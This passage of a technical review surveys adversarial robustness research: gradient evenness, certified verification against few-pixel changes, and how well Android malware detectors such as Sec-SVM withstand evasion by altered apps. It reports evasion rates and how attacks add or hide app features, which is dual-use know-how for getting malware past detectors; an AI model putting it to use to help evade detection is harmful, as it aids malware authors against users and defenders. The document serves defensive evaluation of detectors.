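*Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) proposes a remedy. It first trains an ordinary network, whose gradients are more even. It then trains a second network adversarially, with an extra term, weighted by λ, that rewards gradients pointing in a similar direction to the first network's.

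One test on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, covered the pixels that mattered most to each network. The error rate was 13.7% for the ordinary network, 40.8% after standard adversarial training, and 24.2% with the new method at λ = 4. With one type of random noise, the new method reduced the error rate from 53% to 32%. The method largely kept the protection against dense attacks.

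The paper explains the gain with a linear model. If zero-mean noise with variance σ² is added to k pixels, the variance of the score is σ² times the sum of those pixels' squared weights. For a fixed sum of absolute weights, this variance is smallest when the absolute weights are equal. For example, two pixels with weights of 2 and 0 give a variance of 4σ², while two with weights of 1 give 2σ².

Evenness is only part of the explanation. In the test that covered important pixels, the ordinary network made fewer errors than the one with standard adversarial training, even though its sum of squared weights was about 166, compared with 1.1. The paper attributes this to the ordinary network's higher confidence on unaltered images, 97% compared with 77%. As with linear classifiers, robustness depends on the weight of the changed features relative to the score. On the small photographs of CIFAR-100,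 the ordinary network also had more even attributions, but it wasn't more robust to noise or covered pixels.

These tests changed either random pixels or those with the highest attributions, without searching for the most damaging combination. They therefore give little indication of how well the networks would withstand a sparse attack that does search for it.

Other training methods aim for stable attributions, which barely change when the input does. This goal can conflict with evenness. Chalasani and colleagues proved that for one-layer models, a natural penalty on unstable attributions is equivalent to adversarial training against dense attacks, which makes attributions less even. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) trains models to have concentrated attributions for the correct class and uniform ones for a wrong class.

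Anyone who wants to use evenness as a warning sign still needs stable attributions, because attackers can alter an input so that its attributions change while the model's output stays almost the same. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that ordinary training can make attributions more stable with almost no extra computation. They also proved that this gain often doesn't extend to attributions based on attention, the mechanism transformer networks use to weigh parts of their input.

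### Proving that no few changes are enough

Exact verification determines, for one input and one trained network, whether any change to at most k features alters the decision. Unlike voting certificates, it works on an ordinary network, without dividing the features into groups. If a verifier proves that changing four features is never enough to alter the decision, and an attack succeeds by changing five, then five is the minimum number of features that must change.

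Sorting the features' contributions is enough to measure how many features a linear classifier depends on, but this is harder for a neural network because there are so many combinations to check. A 28-by-28-pixel image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, and each pixel in a set can take many values.

Verifiers avoid checking every set of t pixels by computing a lower bound on the network's margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes. They enclose each nonlinear unit between two straight lines, so the margin can't fall below some linear function of the pixels. Minimising that function over all changes to t pixels again only requires sorting. The decision is safe if the minimum is above zero, and may still be safe if it isn't, because the lines only approximate the units.

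Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, identified the smallest convex set containing every image that differs from the original in at most t pixels. If each pixel's change is measured as a fraction of the furthest it could move in that direction, the set consists of all valid images whose fractions add up to at most t. With t = 2, this includes an image in which ten pixels have each moved a fifth of the way. A linear function has the same minimum over both sets, so sorting loses no precision at this step, but any linear limit that holds for all the sparse changes also holds for these mixtures.

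In their example, three pixels range from −1 to 1 and have values of −0.3, 0 and 0.65. The function 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ equals 3.95 there, and changing each pixel can lower it by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55. The attacker may change two:

| Changes that the verifier allows for | Lowest value of the function | Proves the example network safe? |
|---|---|---|
| All three pixels | 3.95 − 1.4 − 3 − 11.55 = −12 | no |
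| The two most damaging pixels | 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6 | yes |
| Fractions adding up to 2, ignoring the valid range | 3.95 − 2 · 11.55 = −19.15 | no |

When there are many pixels, the third set has almost the same volume as the convex set, but it lets the attacker move the most damaging pixel twice as far as that pixel's range permits. The third set's corners, where linear functions reach their minimum, are therefore much further out than the convex set's.

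Even the tightest linear limits often fail on their own. For one small fully connected network, they were enough to prove the safety of 94 of the 97 digits that are actually safe against single-pixel changes. They worked for none of 94 digits on a large convolutional network, and for no images on networks trained on clothing images or colour photographs.

### Splitting the problem into smaller ones

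A verifier can make the limits tighter by considering fewer pixels at a time. CoVerD, introduced in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), picks large sets of pixels so that every combination of t pixels lies inside at least one set. For example, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover all six pairs of the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8, so three checks replace six. If the verifier can't prove a set safe, it splits that set into smaller ones. Once a set has shrunk to t pixels, a slower exact solver checks it.

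Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added the sorted limits to CoVerD. The verifier could then prove larger sets safe, so it needed fewer of them. It ran 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on CoVerD's hardest tests, with a geometric mean speedup of 3.16. Those tests ran on eight GPUs, with up to five hours per image.

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that can also split the problem by assuming that one particular pixel is among the changed ones. For a 28-by-28 image, this gives 784 smaller problems. Once the verifier has proved one of them safe, it can skip every combination that includes that pixel. It first tries a sample of subproblems, then picks the way of splitting that it predicts will be fastest. On one network, with five changed pixels, the full method proved 61 of 70 images safe, compared with 49 using only the single-pixel split and 56 using only covering sets.

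Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks with between 384 and 34,688 neurons. The table combines the 11 networks that they tested with up to six changed pixels. Each case is one image that one network classified correctly, and the verifier had 30 minutes for each:

| Pixels changed | Cases | Attack already known | Proved safe | Not proved safe, no attack known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,058 | 118 | 940 | 0 |
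| 4 | 1,058 | 209 | 839 | 10 |
| 5 | 1,058 | 318 | 641 | 99 |
| 6 | 1,058 | 412 | 367 | 279 |

Attacks and proofs together settled every case with three changed pixels, but left more than a quarter open with six. With five, the version of CoVerD with sorted limits proved 375 cases safe, compared with 100 for the original in the same time. Deng and colleagues tested the network with 34,688 neurons only with three changed pixels, and FocusBranch proved eight of nine candidate images safe in about 13 minutes each. For a network that classifies colour photographs, it proved four of five images safe.

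One network with 1,000 neurons was tested in two versions, the original and one trained against sparse changes. Known six-pixel attacks succeeded on 40 images against each version. But the training made robustness easier to prove, as the verifier proved 29 images safe for the version trained against sparse changes and only 13 for the original.

These tests all used images with about a thousand pixels or fewer. Drebin's reduced list of 10,000 features has about 350,000 times as many combinations of five as a 28-by-28 image, and its full list has far more. But some aspects of malware detection would make verification easier. A yes/no feature has only one other value, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's limits allow a different range for each feature, so a verifier could exclude removals by letting features rise from 0 to 1 but not fall. No one has tested whether that would be enough for a malware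 detector with thousands of features.

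## Tests with attackers who must alter real files

Most of the attacks described so far changed a feature vector, the list of feature values that a classifier receives. A malware author can't edit that list directly and must change the app from which the detector extracts it. The app has to keep working, which rules out many changes that are easy to make in a list of numbers. But one edit to the app can also change many features at once, and weight limits restrict the influence of each feature rather than the combined effect of an edit.

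### How side effects change the count

In the extended version of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) call features that change only because the app has to keep working "side-effect features". For example, adding a function call may require adding a permission, and Drebin counts both as features. An attacker often can't predict all the side effects of an edit, and these side effects may move the score in either direction.

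Suppose a classifier's weights all lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and a malicious app scores 2.0. Evasion then takes more than 2.0/0.5 = 4 feature changes, so at least five. The attacker can choose among three edits, each of which adds one intended feature and some side-effect features:

| Edit | Weight of intended feature | Weights of side-effect features | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −0.4, −0.4, −0.3, −0.3, −0.2 | −0.1 |
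| B | −0.5 | +0.3, +0.2 | 2.0 |
| C | −0.5 | +0.5, +0.3 | 2.3 |

Edit A evades the classifier on its own. This is consistent with the formula because the edit changes six features, even though the attacker makes only one edit. Edit B achieves nothing, and edit C makes the app look more suspicious. An attack on the feature vector would have treated the three intended features as equally useful.

If no edit changes more than s features, the formula becomes

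number of edits > f(x) / (s · ‖w‖∞)

With s = 6, the right-hand side is 2.0/3.0 ≈ 0.67, so the guaranteed minimum is one edit. Side effects like those of edit B don't reliably raise this minimum. Suppose another edit adds a different feature with a weight of −0.5 and the same two side-effect features. Edit B and this edit each leave the score at 2.0 when made alone, but together they lower it to 1.5 because the shared side effects count only once.

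The restrictions on real files help the defender, because an evasive feature vector may not correspond to any working app. Tests on feature vectors can therefore exaggerate the danger. An app can evade a detector only if its feature vector does, so a proof that no permitted feature vector evades the detector also covers every real app, as long as the permitted changes include all side effects of altering the file.

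### Sec-SVM against altered apps

The first (2020) version of the study by Cortellazzi and colleagues tested whether the weight limits still work when the attacker has to produce real apps. It used 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious Android apps from 2017 and 2018. (The extended version describes the data as 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018.) Both the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM used 10,000 of Drebin's features. Sec-SVM's largest permitted weight was 0.25, chosen so that the area under the ROC curve would fall by no more than 2%.

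Without an attack, the ordinary SVM detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (90%), while Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69%). In Sec-SVM's original tests, it was only slightly worse than the ordinary SVM at a 1% false-positive rate. The choice of thresholds may explain part of the larger gap here. The small loss in the area under the curve suggests that Sec-SVM still ranked apps well, so a lower threshold might have detected some of the missed malware while raising more false alarms.

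The attacker knew each classifier completely and could only add content. Except for apps on which the software tools failed, the attacker could alter every malicious app that either classifier had caught so that the same classifier missed it. Evading Sec-SVM took more added features, over 50 on average according to the study. Producing an altered app took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than about 33 minutes.

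The study also compared the altered apps with ordinary benign ones. Altering apps to evade Sec-SVM tended to push their overall statistics towards the upper end of the benign range, but most stayed within it. These apps differed little from those altered to evade the SVM, so the extra feature changes needed to evade Sec-SVM didn't make the attack much more conspicuous.

### Did the altered apps still work?

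The 2020 study checked only that altered apps installed and started, but an app can pass that check after losing its malicious function. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *DroidBreaker*. They ran original and altered apps on a phone for four minutes each, with the same automated interactions, and compared which system functions the apps called.

They first repeated the 2020 attack with its original software on 100 malicious apps that the detectors had caught. It produced only four apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM. After one repair, it produced all 100, but none of those tested would run. After another repair, all 50 tested apps ran, but only 32 (per the results table) or 38 (per the text) behaved as before. The 100% evasion rate from 2020 therefore overstated how many usable apps the attack could produce.

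The repaired attack also shows how large side effects can be:

| Average per app | Drebin | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Features the attack expected to change | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Features it actually changed | 20.7 | 26.6 |

Sec-SVM raised the expected number of changes by a factor of 2.7 but the actual number by a factor of only 1.3, because both sets of apps also gained 13 to 16 unplanned features. The altered apps were on average about 24%, or roughly 1 MB, larger.

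Scano and colleagues' own attack, DroidBreaker, can add features and hide existing ones. With full knowledge of the detector and a limit of 50 changed features, it evaded Drebin and Sec-SVM every time. It changed an average of 1.0 features per app against Drebin and 6.2 against Sec-SVM, the same as an attack that edited feature vectors directly. Apps grew by 0.17%. Of the 50 apps tested, 46 kept their behaviour. Two of the other four also broke when the researchers unpacked and repacked them without changes, and the monitoring software couldn't follow the remaining two properly.

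So better tools removed most of the side effects that had made real apps harder to alter. The simpler feature-vector test gave the right result, at least for this attack and these features.

### What attackers knew and how much they could change

Other tests gave the attackers less information or used newer apps. In DroidBreaker's less informed version, the attacker didn't know the detector's features or weights but could submit 40 altered versions of an app and see their scores. Herzog and colleagues included Sec-SVM in a benchmark on Google Play apps. They calculated the results from the recorded effects of real edits instead of building every altered app. The last row of the table converts the results of the Android malware competition mentioned earlier into evasion rates:

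| Test | What the attacker knew | Limit per app | Drebin evaded | Sec-SVM evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 study | everything | additions only, no fixed number | 100% | 100% |
| DroidBreaker, apps from 2018 | everything | 50 features | 100% | 100% |
| DroidBreaker, apps from 2018 | scores from 40 queries | 300 edits | 94% | 96% |
| DroidBreaker, apps from 2020 to 2022 | scores from 40 queries | 300 edits | 96% | 95% |
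| Google Play benchmark, apps from 2022 to 2024 | everything | 100 added pieces of code | 100% | 100% |
| Android competition, apps from 2020 to 2022 | neither the model nor its features | 100 features | about 95% | about 84% |

The percentages are shares of the malware that the detector caught before the attack. They include altered apps that no longer worked, and excluding those would lower DroidBreaker's success rates in the 40-query tests to between 86% and 88%. An older attack with the same number of queries did much worse on the apps from 2020 to 2022, evading Drebin in 31% of cases and Sec-SVM in 33%. Only about 56% of its altered apps still worked, so its real success rate was probably below 20% for both. Weak attacks can therefore make both detectors look fairly secure, but they don't show an advantage for Sec-SVM.

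In the competition, as Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe it, the attackers edited app files without knowing the model or its features. Sec-SVM caught three times as much of the altered malware as Drebin did, but missed most of it.

### A correct limit that is too small

These results are consistent with the formula for the minimum number of changes. Evading Sec-SVM took more feature changes than evading Drebin, but the guaranteed minimum was too small to prevent evasion.

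With the 2020 study's limit of 0.25, an app withstands any four changes if it scores 1, the margin that SVM training aims for. It would have to score at least 12.5 to withstand any 50.

A designer could tighten the limit instead. For an app with a score of 1 to withstand 50 changes, the limit must be 0.02. If the bias is zero, an app then needs at least 50 suspicious features to reach that score, even if all of them have the maximum weight. Few apps have so many. In Herzog and colleagues' data, the median app contains 199 feature strings, and a detector's list of 10,000 features typically covers 28% of them, or roughly 55. Almost all of those 55 would have to be suspicious and have the maximum weight.

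Defences without a mathematical limit can also appear robust only because the attacks used to test them were poor. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested eight Android malware detectors, including an undefended neural network but not Sec-SVM. The attacker knew each detector completely and changed feature vectors rather than apps.

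Four of the detectors included a second model meant to recognise altered inputs. The attack evaded each of them more than 90% of the time with fewer than ten changes, and every time with 20. Against the strongest defence, PAD-SMA, 15 earlier attacks had succeeded less than 17% of the time, even with no limit on the number of changes. The new attack succeeded against it 36% of the time with fewer than ten changes, 90% with up to 50, and 95% with no limit. The earlier attacks had therefore missed many possible evasions.

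The 36% is more informative about PAD-SMA than the 95%, because an attacker who can change any number of features can often copy a benign app's features outright. PAD-SMA was also less accurate on benign apps and needed much more computation than the next-best defence. Such a misleading test is less likely for Sec-SVM, because when the attacker can change features independently, sorting is enough to find the strongest attack on a linear classifier.

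### Training on altered apps

Since weight limits alone leave so much malware undetected, a designer might also train on examples of altered apps, and it matters whether those examples are real files. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) compared classifiers retrained on altered feature vectors with classifiers retrained on altered apps. The gap between the two reached 96%. Retraining on feature vectors helped less against attacks with real files, and sometimes not at all. Retraining on one kind of real-file attack could also help against others.

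Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, say it is poorly understood how well adversarial training works for real malware detection, partly because earlier studies looked separately at factors such as how realistic the adversarial examples were.

Herzog and colleagues tested what happens when altered apps reach the detector's training data in normal use. Their white-box attacker altered every malicious app from January 2022 onwards, and each detector learned from a selection of new apps every month. The table gives the share of caught malware that could still evade each detector. It also gives the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100:

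| Detector | Evasion without learning from attacks | Evasion with learning from attacks | F1 with learning from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |
| Sec-SVM | 100% | 86% | 5.5 |
| DeepDrebin, a simple neural network | 100% | 55% | 17.4 |
| DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning | 100% | 26% | 32.3 |

Sec-SVM benefited more than Drebin, but both did much worse than the neural networks, probably mainly because both are linear, not because Sec-SVM limits its weights. When the attacker also kept the apps from being selected for labelling, Sec-SVM's evasion rate rose to 90% and its F1 score fell to 3.4.

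### How capped weights hold up over the years

Spreading weight across features might also help a detector stay accurate over time, because losing any one feature would then matter less. The benchmark by Herzog and colleagues gives the best available comparison. It covers 224,965 apps, all from Google Play, which reduces the risk that differences between app stores distort the results. Each detector was trained on apps from 2021 and then received 400 newly labelled apps a month, chosen because its predictions for them were the least certain. After six months for adjusting the settings, the test ran from July 2022 to December 2024. About a tenth of the apps were malicious.

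Without attacks, Sec-SVM had an average F1 score of 26.9 over the 30 months, compared with 30.5 for Drebin and 43.6 for DRMD. So even with monthly updates, capped weights gave no overall advantage on newer apps. All these detectors used the same 10,000 features, so the comparison between Sec-SVM and Drebin is fairly direct. If the features had differed, even two detectors of the same kind could easily have been further apart than the 3.6 points between Sec-SVM and Drebin.

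The average doesn't show whether Sec-SVM declined more slowly from a lower starting point, and monthly retraining hides some of the decline. The competition tested detectors on later apps without retraining them, and Sec-SVM caught almost as much unaltered malware as Drebin did. The limits therefore reduced detection only slightly there, but again did not improve it.

A detector could also become easier to evade as it ages. If new malware has fewer features that the detector recognises as suspicious, it starts with a lower score, and the same weight limit then guarantees a smaller minimum number of changes for the attacker. Few studies have measured ageing and evasion together, and *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) describes their interaction as insufficiently characterised. It examines more than a decade of Android apps under three conditions: training and testing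 within one year, testing on other years without updates, and retraining on all the data collected so far.

### More work, or only more changes?

These results may show that the limits make evasion more work for the attacker. The most direct evidence is that DroidBreaker made an average of 6.2 feature changes against Sec-SVM, compared with 1.0 against Drebin. The competition also supports this, since attackers who didn't know the detector evaded Sec-SVM less often. About five more changes could be a burden for someone who alters apps by hand or whose tools often break them.

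The other interpretation is that automation makes the additional changes so easy that their number hardly matters. In every white-box test in the table, the attack evaded Sec-SVM completely. The attacks timed in 2020 usually took less than two minutes per app, and DroidBreaker's apps were barely larger than the originals. Even random additions often worked in the Google Play benchmark. With up to 100 of them, an attacker who knew nothing about the features got 62% of the malware that detectors had caught past them, averaged over all detectors that additions can fool. An attacker who knew the features but still chose at random got 83% past them.

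The second reading fits the evidence better for attackers with good tools. The number of changed features measures an attacker's work only if each change takes effort, and in these tests each change took almost none. Software bugs made the 2020 attack much less practical than it seemed, but defenders can't assume that attackers will never fix them.

If attackers can add features with almost no effort, a monotonic classifier, which makes additions useless for evasion, is a better defense than one that makes each addition slightly less useful. Raising Sec-SVM's lower weight limit to zero would make it monotonic. Herzog and colleagues tested a monotonic linear detector, and no attack evaded it. Its F1 score without attacks was 23.6, only 3.3 points below Sec-SVM's.

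Their own detector, MalSets, loses less accuracy. It uses a general text model and a small neural network to convert each feature string into a list of numbers, then keeps only the largest value at each position across the lists. Added features can raise these maximums but can't lower them, and the maximums have only non-negative weights in the final score. MalSets had an F1 score of 38.4 both with and without attacks. A version that allowed negative weights scored 48.1 without attacks. These tests only added features. DroidBreaker can also hide suspicious features already in an app, which could lower either detector's score.
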